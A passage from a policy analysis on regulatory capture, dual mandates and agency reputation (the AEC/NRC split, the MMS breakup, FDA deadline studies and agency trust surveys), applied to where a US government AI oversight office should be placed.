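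Dependence on the industry's information can affect even an official who wants nothing from it. Before regulators proposed the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading on their own account, they held hundreds of meetings with outsiders. Carpenter, speaking from memory on Conversations with Tyler (2021), said about 90 percent of those meetings were with large banks, their law firms and their trade associations. The public could comment only after the regulators had a draft. Kwak gives the example of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which let the big investment banks use their own internal models to calculate how much capital they had. An AI overseer that relies on developers' own test results is in much the same position, even if every result is honest, because the developers have chosen which tests to run.

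Kwak mainly discusses capture through a shared outlook, which he calls cultural capture. He argues that regulators are more likely to accept a position from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people they know socially. In one experiment he cites, researchers declared some participants "stars" after a trivia quiz, in effect at random, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. He also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by officials from the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. When a bank executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors, the man, who worked for the bank's main regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

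Before Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, none of the four main federal bank regulators had protecting consumers as its primary job, so few people joined them for that purpose. By contrast, people who apply to an environmental agency usually care about the environment already. The kind of recruits an AI safety office attracts might therefore give it some protection against capture, but many of them would come from the same graduate programs and social circles as the developers' staff.

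Cultural capture is very hard to prove. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that regulatory decisions always have several possible causes, and that nobody keeps data on whose children go to school together. Carpenter and Moss apply their usual test, counting a change in outlook as capture only if companies deliberately caused it for their own benefit and the public lost by it. The route to capture still matters in practice because the remedies differ. Public funding can reduce dependence on fees, a waiting period before officials join a company can weaken the pull of jobs, and government testers can reduce dependence on developers' data. None of these would do much about a shared outlook, for which the most promising remedy is probably hiring people from more varied backgrounds.

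### Why the second mission suffers

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that an agency with several goals will neglect some of them even if no company has any influence over it. He borrows from the economics of employment, treating Congress as the employer and the agency as the employee. Neglect is likely when the goals compete, so that work on one makes another harder to achieve, and when one goal is harder to measure than the rest. Congress rewards the results it can see, so the agency puts its effort there. This happens even if the agency's officials want exactly what Congress wants, as long as Congress can't be sure that they do.

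In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an office must help American AI companies win foreign customers and also find dangerous flaws in their models. It tests ten models a year, and on average one has a serious flaw. The director moves several evaluators to export work, which raises the chance of missing a flaw from 10% to 20%, or one extra missed flaw every ten years on average. The new export deals will appear in the next quarterly report, but no congressional committee could detect the decline in safety before something went wrong, and it might not detect it afterward either.

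The political scientist James Q. Wilson described a related problem in *Bureaucracy* (1989), on which Biber draws. Government can't pay large bonuses, so it depends on staff who believe in a mission. A strong mission makes people work hard at the central task, but it also makes them treat other duties as distractions. Wilson also observed that in some agencies managers can see what their staff do but not what it achieves. In safety regulation, for example, managers can often count inspections but not the accidents they prevent. Staff in such agencies tend to follow procedure closely because that is what their managers can check.

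Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, tested the common belief that regulators with other duties do worse. Using the White House budget office's ratings of federal programs, he found that agencies combining regulation with other work achieved less of what they set out to do. He also found that splitting them up can make matters worse, because tasks with conflicting purposes may still need close coordination. After the 2008 crisis, for example, critics wanted Congress to take bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve, arguing that the Fed might set interest rates to protect banks it had supervised badly. Fed officials replied that supervision gave them information they needed to set rates and to lend in a panic. Congress left supervision with the Fed but moved consumer protection to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is formally part of the Fed but has its own head,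 appointed by the president.

A similar difficulty would arise with AI. Measuring what a model can do and deciding whether a company may release it serve different purposes, but both require the same test results and much the same expertise. If separate agencies do this work, somebody has to make sure the results reach the people making the decision.

Biber also considers remedies other than splitting. Congress can take a decision back, as it did in 1964 by reserving for itself the power to designate wilderness, partly because critics thought the Forest Service cared too much about timber. It can also require an agency to study what it would rather ignore. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 made agencies assess the environmental effects of their projects, so they had to hire biologists and other specialists, some of whom gradually changed how their colleagues thought.

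Another approach is to have a second agency comment on the first agency's decisions. J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman described it in *Public Agencies As Lobbyists* (Freeman, 2005). In the version that Biber summarizes, the second agency can't overrule the first, but its comments put a neglected goal on the record and give Congress something to ask about. Some evidence comes from hydroelectric dams. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses private dams, and federal and state wildlife agencies recommend conditions to protect fish. *Testing theories of agency behavior* (2001) examined 933 of these recommendations for 72 projects relicensed between 1980 and 1996. A 1986 law that required the commission to give wildlife equal consideration with power substantially changed its decisions, while the arrival of the Clinton administration had mixed effects. The wildlife agencies had made recommendations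 all along, so their lobbying seems to have worked much better once a statute required the commission to take it seriously.

Biber's stronger version gives the second agency a veto, like the one wildlife officials effectively have when a federal project threatens an endangered species. A veto is harder to ignore, but it also leads to more lawsuits and delay. For AI, the weaker version might have NIST's scientists publish an opinion on each release decision the Commerce Department makes. The scientists would have many conflicts to expose because of the department's mix of duties.

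### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), like the federal aviation regulator, had a dual mandate, meaning a legal duty both to promote an industry and to police it. From 1954 the AEC was supposed to build up a private nuclear power industry while judging whether each reactor was safe. In 1961 it put its regulatory staff under a separate director, but the same commissioners still ran both sides. Critics said the conflict made it a poor safety regulator, and in 1974 Congress split the agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, while research and development went to a body that later became part of the Energy Department.

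The NRC opened in January 1975 with the AEC's regulatory staff, most of its rules, and a former AEC commissioner, William Anders, as chairman. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission of inquiry, led by John Kemeny, reported that some of the AEC's old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. It concluded that the NRC, with its existing organization, staff and attitudes, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety.

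The inquiry also found that nobody had given the operators at Three Mile Island a clear warning about a mistake made at a similar reactor in Ohio. In 1977 a valve stuck open there, and the operators shut off emergency cooling too soon. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed both reactors, warned colleagues that the same mistake could uncover a reactor's core, and NRC staff also noticed the danger. The operators at Three Mile Island went on to make the same mistake. The NRC no longer had a duty to promote nuclear power, but it still lacked a reliable way to learn from the companies it regulated, or to act on what it learned.

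This doesn't show that the split was a mistake. An undivided AEC might have done worse, and four years is a short time to change a staff's habits. American reactors did become safer in the following decades, but by then the accident had frightened the industry and its regulator, and operators had much more experience. Too many other things changed for a before-and-after comparison to isolate the split's effect.

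More than forty years after the split, Carpenter said on Conversations with Tyler that the NRC was a plausible case of capture, partly because nuclear regulators share a professional training that inclines them to think well of nuclear power. This would not meet the standard for capture that he and Moss set, since he gave no evidence that power companies had arranged the training for their own benefit. But it fits Kwak's account of a shared outlook fairly well, and a statute that separates two agencies does not change how their engineers were trained.

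### The Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 to lease the seabed to oil companies, regulate their drilling and collect the government's share of the money. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while drilling a well for BP. Eleven people died, and several million barrels of oil spilled. About a month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up MMS because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions."

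The revenue office separated from the rest in October 2010. A year later the department divided the remainder into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, for leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, for safety. An independent commission appointed by President Obama had also called for separating safety from leasing, according to E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*.

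In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau had made limited progress on long-standing weaknesses in how it investigated incidents and enforced its rules. It still used investigation procedures from before the spill. The GAO had also reported that the department struggled to hire and keep engineers and inspectors because oil companies paid more. The new bureau had inherited MMS's staff and regulated the same companies, which still knew more about their wells than its inspectors did.

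It is also uncertain whether the conflict of missions caused the failure. Carrigan studied MMS in depth and argued that political and public preferences, as well as its internal structure, shaped its priorities. If Congress, presidents and many voters want more offshore oil, a separate safety bureau will face that pressure too. Carpenter and Moss were also cautious about the reports of MMS inspectors socializing with oil company managers. They compared such evidence to a quarrel between a father and son shortly before the father's murder, which would justify investigating the son but not convicting him.

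The separation lasted less than fifteen years. In April 2026 the Interior Department said it would merge the leasing and safety bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration (*Interior Department to merge offshore oil and gas regulatory agencies*, Oil & Gas Journal, 2026). Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order in July (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). The department promised better coordination and said it would keep all existing safety standards, JPT reported. Senior Democrats asked the GAO to investigate whether the merger would weaken oversight (*Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026).

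Juliette Kayyem, whom Obama chose to direct the spill response, told E&E News that in a combined agency the push for licensing "starts to overwhelm." Jim Noe, an energy lawyer at Holland & Knight, told the same outlet that the merger came from a long-running effort to improve efficiency, not from oil industry pressure. He is hardly neutral, but if he is right, the merger isn't capture.

*Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* (Anchondo 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Interior Department proposed easing safety requirements for Arctic drilling, the Trump administration's second attempt to do so. The first was during Trump's first term, when the safety bureau was still separate from the leasing bureau. Separation may have helped inspectors resist colleagues who wanted to sell leases, but it gave them little protection from a president who wanted looser rules, and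 both bureaus answered to the same secretary. An AI safety bureau next to a trade promotion bureau inside the Commerce Department would have the same weakness.

### Can a safety regulator be too single-minded?

If nobody at an agency has to care whether an industry succeeds, its officials may give too little weight to the harm caused by delay. Critics of the NRC say this happened with nuclear power. Tyler Cowen, the economist who interviewed Carpenter, objected that an industry that can hardly get a new plant built does not look like it has captured its regulators. Carpenter replied that restricting supply lets existing companies charge more. This is Stigler's argument about keeping out rivals, but more evidence is needed to show that existing nuclear companies wanted the restrictions or pushed for them.

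President Trump made the critics' case in a May 2025 executive order on reforming the NRC. According to the order, the government authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of those authorized since then had entered commercial operation. These dates don't fit the 1974 split very well, since the NRC kept issuing construction permits for its first three years. Utilities had also begun canceling reactors in the mid-1970s as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became more expensive. Cowen himself put much of the blame on state and local governments.

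In 2012 the NRC approved two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and two more in South Carolina. The Georgia reactors started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, years late and far over budget, and the owners of the South Carolina pair abandoned construction in 2017. Licensing rules may have added to the cost, but all four reactors had the NRC's permission and were still extremely difficult to build. The NRC may well be too cautious, but the small number of new reactors is poor evidence of how much its caution matters.

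Congress has nonetheless moved the NRC partway back toward its predecessor, the AEC. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy, and the new statement includes "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology. The 2025 order went further, calling for decisions on new reactors within eighteen months. The NRC still lacks a full dual mandate because it has no duty to find customers for reactors, a duty the AEC in effect had. It is too early to know whether the changes will lead to more reactors or more accidents, which could take decades to show up.

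Congress could give an AI regulator a reason to consider the harm delay can cause without making it responsible for the industry's growth. For example, Congress could set a time limit for each decision and require the regulator to publish how long its reviews take. But officials who run out of time may approve a model they haven't finished testing.

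## Statistical studies of how reputation affects agency decisions

The FDA has reviewed new drugs under deadlines since the early 1990s, so researchers can check whether officials who are running out of time approve drugs they shouldn't. They probably do, though some of the evidence had to be corrected. This research belongs to a small group of statistical studies that test whether agencies' concern for their reputation affects their decisions. Most of these studies follow a single agency over several years as its press coverage, deadlines or staff change, so they provide better evidence that officials respond to pressure than of how the same officials would behave in a different department.

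### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Under a 1992 law, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA had to finish 90% of its reviews on time. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which treat an unmet need or clearly improve on existing treatments. For other drugs it was twelve months, which Congress cut to ten months in 1997. Critics at the time said the fees would make the FDA too dependent on the companies, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

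Missing deadlines embarrassed the FDA immediately and put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk, whereas a bad approval might not be discovered for years. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) argued that deadlines therefore create a conflict between an agency's short-run reputation for promptness and its long-run reputation for expertise, and they suspected that agencies often favored promptness.

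They used 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month of its review, if it hadn't already. For priority drugs under the six-month limit, the approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth and twelve times the rate in the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed. When the limit for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the peak moved with it, which is hard to explain on medical grounds.

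The claim about safety was much more controversial. Carpenter, the medical student Evan Zucker and the physician Jerry Avorn first made it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it left the market for safety reasons or later received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. By their count, 14% of drugs approved close to a deadline had such a problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA replied that its own records showed different approval times. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation at the agency, rejected the idea that deadlines affected safety and said the "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready," according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

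Carpenter published corrected figures that summer. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that he admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, said the FDA had also missed many, and released his raw data. The new figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others, which reduced the ratio from nearly five to one to three to one. These percentages also rest on very few drugs, about 13 in the first group and 11 in the second. If three of those 13 were misclassified, the 15% would fall to about 11%.

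The 2012 study repeated the comparison with 337 drugs. It accounted for the disease each drug treated, how many drugs for that disease already existed, whether the drug had priority and how many approvals the company had won before. The table compares drugs approved in the deadline month or the month before with drugs approved at other times. The ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors.

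| What happened after approval | Ratio, near-deadline drugs to others | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning (odds) | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons (odds) | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (number) | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Company stopped selling a dosage form (odds) | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The ranges are wide, especially for withdrawals. It's reasonable to believe that drugs approved near the deadline were riskier, but the figure of seven is too imprecise to rely on much.

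The drugs themselves might explain the difference, if reviewers cleared the easy ones early and left the doubtful ones until the deadline approached. But drugs approved after the deadline should then have been the most doubtful of all, and the comparison group included them. Carpenter and colleagues also matched near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times. Matching accounts only for recorded features, and they acknowledge that it can't rule out every hidden difference.

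The four researchers think the deadlines cause harm because reviewers skip work at the end of a review, when the FDA writes the drug's label and consults its advisory committees, which are public panels of outside experts. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained that deadlines left too little time for both. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before a committee. Susan Moffitt, one of the four, had argued in a 2010 article that the FDA uses these committees partly to protect its reputation. In her account, a public hearing warns doctors and patients about risks that the agency can't control once a drug is on sale, and it makes a later failure look less like the agency's mistake alone. If she is right, the deadlines discouraged a practice that helped both patients and the FDA's reputation.

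If an AI law gave testers 30 days to clear or refuse a model, they would probably grant many clearances in the last week. They would be tempted to spend less time consulting outsiders and explaining the remaining risks, because nobody would notice right away. Deadlines could still be a good idea overall. Carpenter and colleagues allow that faster access to drugs may have been worth the extra safety problems, though they didn't try to measure that benefit.

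### Patients, news coverage and staff

In an earlier article, published in 2002, Carpenter studied how quickly the FDA approved drugs, using data on about 450 reviewed between 1977 and 2000. Approval came sooner when the disease got more news coverage and when the richest organization representing its patients had more money. Approval time also varied with the number of patient groups, but not linearly. His model of when to stop testing predicts this pattern, because organized and visible patients make approval more politically beneficial.

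But diseases with wealthy charities and a lot of press coverage also tend to be serious, and faster review of drugs for serious diseases makes medical sense. Statistical controls for severity reduce this problem but don't remove it. Companies also choose which diseases to work on. If the largest companies are better at picking diseases with well-organized patients, some of what looks like the patients' influence may be the companies' experience with the FDA.

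Agencies may also work faster because they have more staff. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) analyzed 843 drug applications submitted over the same period and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added. The amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more than whether it came from taxpayers or industry fees. This is mildly reassuring about how fees affect speed, but the analysis didn't cover the quality of the decisions. It's also a reason not to attribute every delay to reputation, since a testing center like CAISI may be slow simply because it is small.

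### How agencies respond to criticism

In *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement* (2013), Moshe Maor and Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan tested whether bad press changes what an agency does. They measured how long two FDA divisions took to decide on warning letters, which tell a company it has broken the rules. The divisions decided faster as coverage of the FDA's consumer protection work became more critical, and more slowly as it became more favorable. The effect also depended on how prominent the coverage was. A well-regarded agency apparently feels able to take its time, which could mean it is being careful or has become complacent.

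Nearly all the criticism in that study was that the FDA enforced too little, so the result doesn't show that criticism generally makes regulators tougher. If most of an AI overseer's critics complained that it was holding up American companies, the same concern for reputation might make it more lenient.

The effect of criticism also depends on how much an agency is already doing. Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2016), in *Responsive Change*, studied how Centrelink, the Australian government's main welfare agency, fought benefit fraud. When one of its outputs was below average, negative coverage led to an increase the following year. When the output was about average, coverage made no difference, and when it was above average, the output tended to fall. When criticized while already producing a lot, the agency seemed to shift its effort to activities such as public relations and meetings with interested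 groups. Unusually low figures tend to recover by themselves, so the finding depends on how well the analysis separated the effect of bad press from that ordinary recovery. If the finding holds up, criticizing an agency that already tests many AI systems might lead it to do less testing and more public relations.

Agencies can also respond to criticism just by making public statements. In *Organizational Reputation, the Content of Public Allegations, and Regulatory Communication*, Gilad, Maor and Ben-Nun Bloom (2015) analyzed how Israel's banking regulator answered public comments between 1996 and 2012. When people accused it of being too lenient, it was more likely to admit a problem, although it mostly blamed somebody else. When people accused it of regulating too much, it tended to deny the charge. The regulator was evidently more worried about seeming too lenient. In *Organizational Reputation,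 Regulatory Talk, and Strategic Silence*, Maor, Gilad and Ben-Nun Bloom (2013) had already found that the same regulator tended to keep silent on subjects where its reputation was strong, and to speak up about core duties where its reputation was weaker.

These two studies cover one regulator's public statements and don't show whether it supervised banks any differently. Still, they suggest that an easy way to learn what an overseer is worried about is to look at which complaints it chooses to answer.

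It would be more troubling if threats affected an agency's scientific findings, because an assessment of a chemical or an AI model isn't supposed to depend on who is angry. Rimkutė examined this question in a 2018 study of an EU agency's scientific opinions, and her later review of the field includes such work among the things agencies adjust to protect their reputations. But a change in an agency's opinion during a controversy doesn't prove that it gave in to pressure. Controversies often begin when someone publishes new evidence, and a good scientific agency should change its mind when that happens.

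### A scandal at the SEC

The SEC, which polices American financial markets, is a useful case because its reputation suffered for reasons unrelated to its work. In April 2010, its inspector general revealed that 33 employees and contractors had regularly viewed pornography on government computers. They were less than 1% of the workforce, but a member of Congress claimed that senior officials had been looking at pornography when they should have been trying to prevent the financial crisis.

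The accounting professors James Blann and Roger White studied this episode in *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Some of the offenders worked in six of the SEC's eleven regional offices. Blann and White compared those six with the other five in each quarter from 2008 to 2013. Anything that affected all eleven offices equally, such as the new financial laws of 2010, could not explain a difference between the two groups.

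The implicated offices opened about 145% more investigations of public companies in the quarter when the scandal broke. For a typical office, that meant about five new investigations instead of two. The same thing happened a year later, when a court forced the SEC to name the offices. Each surge lasted about one quarter. The SEC also issued more enforcement releases for serious accounting cases in the offices' regions. These cases usually take years, so the offices had probably hurried to finish ones they had already started. Blann and White can't say whether the offices did extra work or only timed it conveniently.

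The figures on new investigations were confidential at the time, so the offices can't have been using them to impress investors or the press. Blann and White conclude that the offices were responding to the SEC's leaders and to Congress. This suggests that the audience that matters most to an agency's reputation may be inside the government. But the offices may simply have been following the leaders' orders to do more. SEC headquarters more than doubled its own investigations of companies in the implicated regions, although only the first of its two increases was statistically significant.

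The sample of eleven offices is small, and so is the increase of three investigations per office. But the study comes closer than the others to isolating the effect of damage to reputation, because watching pornography has so little to do with a region's accounting fraud. It also shows that an agency's responsiveness can do harm. Earlier research found that a company's share price typically falls by about 10% when an SEC investigation becomes known, and some companies were presumably investigated because of a scandal in which they had no part. An AI developer could likewise be investigated because its overseer needed to look tough.

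Staff numbers at the implicated offices also fell by about 5.5% after the public learned which offices were involved, because they hired fewer people and more people left. Consistent with this, *Organizational Reputation and Staff Retention in the Constitutional Autonomous Agencies in Mexico* (Bustos Pérez, 2021) surveyed employees at five Mexican agencies and found that a good reputation was an important part of their decisions to stay. An AI testing office might lose people even faster, because AI developers can offer high pay.

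### Forecasts from agencies with different legal positions

The SEC's regional offices all had the same place in government, and so did the two FDA divisions. Comparing agencies that do the same job from different legal positions would be more useful for deciding where AI oversight belongs. Economic forecasting allows this because several federal agencies predict the same things, and anyone can check later which forecasts were right. Politicians also have a motive to interfere, since optimistic forecasts make their budgets look affordable.

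In 2005 George Krause and James Douglas compared economic and budget forecasts by federal agencies with different degrees of independence, including the Office of Management and Budget, which works for the president, and the Congressional Budget Office. On the whole, the more independent agencies didn't produce better forecasts, although they should have if legal independence protects honest work. Krause and Douglas explained this by arguing that forecasters care about their professional reputations wherever they work, and that this keeps them accurate even when the law gives them little protection from politicians.

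If reputation can keep an agency's staff honest, as people expect independence to do, putting an AI office inside the Commerce Department is less risky than it looks. Congress could worry less about the office's legal status and more about whether its staff belong to a profession that would think less of them for slanting results.

There are several reasons to be careful with this argument. A growth forecast meets the facts within a year or so, while an AI tester that overlooks a danger may never be found out. A new office also has no reputation to lose, so independence might matter most in its first years. And the forecasting agencies may have kept each other honest. If OMB stays accurate partly because the Congressional Budget Office publishes rival numbers, then independence is doing some of the work after all, even though the two agencies' forecasts are equally good. In that case an AI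 office in a department would benefit from having a second tester elsewhere that could publish a different answer. (Failing to find a difference is also weaker evidence than finding one, because small effects are easy to miss.)

Krause and Corder (2007), in *Explaining Bureaucratic Optimism*, argued that concern for reputation restrains an agency less when the agency discounts the future more heavily. An overoptimistic forecast pleases politicians now but embarrasses the agency later. They expected unstable agencies to care less about the later embarrassment, presumably because the people responsible expect to have left by then.

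Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency gains 40 units today by skewing a forecast to please politicians, but loses 100 units in embarrassment when the facts prove it wrong. A stable agency discounts that future loss by 5% a year, and an unstable one by 30%. If the facts will test the forecast in one year, the stable agency values the loss at 95 units and the unstable one at 70, so both stay honest. If the test is five years away, the stable agency values the loss at 77 units and still stays honest, but the unstable one values it at only 17 and gives the politicians what they want.

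Krause and Corder found roughly this pattern when they compared OMB with the Social Security Administration, which they treated as the more stable agency. OMB's long-term forecasts were more optimistic, and the difference grew as the forecasts reached further ahead. But a comparison of two agencies can't establish a general law. OMB's job is to help the president win support for a budget, while Social Security has to work out whether pensions will be affordable decades from now, so their different missions might explain the gap just as well as stability does.

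An agency can be stable and still include political appointees. Krause, Lewis and Douglas (2006) studied revenue forecasts in American states and found that agencies combining political appointees with staff hired on merit made more accurate forecasts than agencies made up entirely of either. This is some evidence for letting the president choose the head of an AI office while protecting the jobs of its scientists.

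CAISI looks weak on the stability test, since it still has no permanent director and may lose senior officials to the White House. If Krause and Corder are right, staff in such an unstable office will be tempted to give reassuring answers, especially about dangers that would take years to appear. Moving CAISI to another department wouldn't fix that unless the move also gave its staff reason to expect to still be there when any wrong answers came to light.

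### Problems of cause and measurement

Congress doesn't assign agencies to departments at random. If researchers found that safety offices inside business-friendly departments were more lenient than those elsewhere, the departments might have made them lenient, or Congress might have wanted lenient regulation and chosen those departments for that reason. In the second case, moving an office would change little as long as Congress wanted the same thing. Researchers couldn't tell these explanations apart with more data of the same kind. They would need a case closer to random assignment, such as a reorganization that moved an office for reasons unrelated to its work.

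Reputation is also hard to measure. Most researchers can't observe what an agency's audiences believe, so they use newspaper coverage instead. Sulitzeanu-Kenan's *Selective Performance Response*, an earlier version of the Australian study, explicitly treats the tone of press coverage as the measure of the agency's reputation. But the same event can produce both bad press and faster action. If a company sells contaminated pills, reporters will criticize the FDA, and FDA lawyers will have an unusually clear case against the company. The FDA would then send a warning letter quickly even if nobody at the agency had read the coverage.

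Press coverage also leaves out the opinions of people who don't write articles. An agency might have an excellent reputation in the newspapers but a terrible one among the scientists it hopes to hire. The problem is worst for the NSA, because reporters can't judge classified tests, so a study based on press coverage would have very little data.

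## Surveys and experiments: which agencies the public trusts

Instead of relying on newspaper coverage, researchers can ask an agency's audiences what they believe about it. They have written questionnaires for this purpose, and pollsters regularly ask Americans about federal agencies. But the polls mostly cover well-known agencies, which leaves out several of the candidates for overseeing AI.

### Turning reputation into a questionnaire

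Lee and Van Ryzin (2017), in *Measuring Bureaucratic Reputation*, described a scale for measuring an agency's reputation among ordinary citizens. They started with thirty statements covering Carpenter's four dimensions and a fifth, how people feel about the agency, and revised them with the help of twenty academic experts. The finished article, *Measuring bureaucratic reputation* (2019), used answers from more than 300 Americans. People who thought an agency competent also tended to think it honest, fair and expert, so the answers formed a single scale. This is a slight problem for the theory, which treats the dimensions as distinct.

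People who rated an agency highly were also more willing to give it autonomy, money and power, as Carpenter would expect. But someone who likes government in general would do both. Andreeva and Willems (2025), in *The bureaucratic reputation scale*, found that the scale worked the same way when people in New Zealand, Austria, Denmark and the Netherlands rated their national banks.

Citizens may give one overall verdict because they know too little to give four. Overman, Busuioc and Wood (2020), in *A Multidimensional Reputation Barometer for Public Agencies*, therefore surveyed people who had dealings with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which checks the safety information that companies submit about their chemicals. The agency identified about 2,100 such people. A third of them answered, and just over half of those respondents worked in manufacturing. The researchers narrowed 41 statements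 to seven, which respondents rated from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree." Three concern results (for example, "ECHA is a competent regulator"), two concern morality ("ECHA has a positive influence on society") and two concern procedure ("Decision-making in ECHA follows due process").

Technical skill didn't emerge as a separate dimension. The three researchers suspect this is because a chemicals regulator can hardly do its job well without expertise, which would also be true of an AI tester. They conclude that only people in contact with the agency at least once a year judge the other three dimensions separately, but the evidence for this is fairly thin. In the second of their two samples, the correlation between the scores for results and morality was 0.87, and among people with at least yearly contact it was 0.83. The two figures are close, although they fall on opposite sides of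 0.85, the usual cutoff for treating two scores as distinct.

Son (2025), in *Measuring the multidimensional reputation of a medicines regulatory agency*, tested forty similar statements on 1,000 members of the South Korean public. Nineteen failed because too many people answered "do not know" or chose the neutral option. Six of the ten statements about morality and six of the ten about procedure failed, but only two of the ten about technical skill did. The public did distinguish procedure from results, so insiders may not be the only people who can tell the dimensions apart. Still, ordinary people seem to find it much easier to judge whether a regulator has experts than whether it treats people fairly.

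An AI overseer's audiences would probably differ in the same way. Most citizens would have only a general impression of the agency, while the people with detailed opinions about its fairness and competence would mostly work for the companies it tests. If the agency surveyed its stakeholders about its performance, it would mainly hear from the industry.

### How the candidates rate

For *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), YouGov asked 1,063 adult citizens in February, "How trustworthy do you rate the following?" The list of 25 agencies included the NSA and two parts of the Commerce Department, the Census Bureau and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which studies the weather and the oceans. It did not include NIST, CISA, the Energy Department, the export bureau or the Commerce Department itself. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of each party's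 supporters who called the agency trustworthy minus the percentage who called it untrustworthy.

| Agency | Relevance to AI oversight | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Democrats, net | Republicans, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | Science agency in Commerce, like NIST | 45% | 11% | +40 | +33 |
| Census Bureau | Statistics agency in Commerce | 38% | 19% | +27 | +21 |
| FDA | Model for approval regulation | 36% | 31% | +11 | +19 |
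| Defense Department | Parent of the NSA | 35% | 33% | −34 | +54 |
| Homeland Security | Parent of CISA | 32% | 37% | −51 | +53 |
| NSA | Candidate | 29% | 29% | −20 | +38 |

NOAA is probably the best available stand-in for NIST. Both parties trust it, so a scientific agency can evidently be trusted while being part of the Commerce Department, though many respondents may not know that NOAA is. NIST is much less visible than NOAA's weather forecasts. When asked about the Bureau of Labor Statistics, another technical agency that few people deal with directly, half the sample answered "neither" or "don't know." A poll about NIST would probably find even more people without an opinion.

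Public support for the security agencies depends on who is president. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans' Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound* (2025), 57% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans viewed Homeland Security favorably in 2024. A year later, with Donald Trump back in office, the figures were 26% and 68%. Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025) reports similar reversals after the changes of president in 2017 and 2021. If Congress gave AI oversight to a security department, that department could expect to lose support in one party and gain it in the other whenever the presidency changed parties.

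Opinion of the Federal Reserve, which is independent, changed much less between the same two Pew surveys. About 60% of Democrats viewed it favorably in both years, while the share of Republicans who did rose from 35% to 41%. This is only weak evidence for a new independent agency, because it is a single case and Pew asked before Trump pressed for the removal of a Fed board member. The National Park Service also has strong support in both parties without being independent, so an agency's subject matter may affect opinion more than its legal position.

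Ratings have generally not improved since then. *U.S. Cabinet Department Job Ratings Worse This Year* (Jones, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Gallup's ratings of the Defense, State and Justice Departments had reached new lows. *Cabinet agencies see declining Republican support* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that Republican support for cabinet departments was falling too, so a security agency can't rely on support even from the president's own party. But in Pew's poll that October, Americans viewed eight of twelve agencies more favorably than unfavorably, and the Park Service, the Weather Service and the Postal Service did especially well (*How Americans View Federal Agencies*, Atske, 2026).

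Public opinion of civil servants has risen at the same time. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that campaigns for better government, found in spring 2026 that 63% of Republicans considered civil servants committed to their work, up from 52% a year earlier (Federal News Network's *The public's opinion of civil servants continues to climb* (2026)). Yet 64% of Americans thought the management of the federal government was headed in the wrong direction (Partnership for Public Service's *Americans continue to disapprove of the management and operations*). A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania similarly found that people had more confidence in career scientists at the health agencies than in the agencies' leaders. An AI office would therefore probably be more convincing if its scientists announced their own findings than if a cabinet secretary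 did.

### The FDA before and after 2024

The most detailed American survey based on Carpenter's four dimensions is about the FDA, and Carpenter helped to conduct it. *Trust in the Food and Drug Administration* (Feldman, Rand and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,021 people in October 2022. Respondents scored the agency from 1 (no confidence) to 4 on each dimension, and the average was 2.87. The FDA scored highest on expertise, at 3.06, followed by 2.82 for following the rules, 2.79 for acting in the public's best interests and 2.78 for competence. Feldman and his colleagues warn that the expertise score may be too high, because people know the FDA is supposed to be scientific and may answer accordingly.

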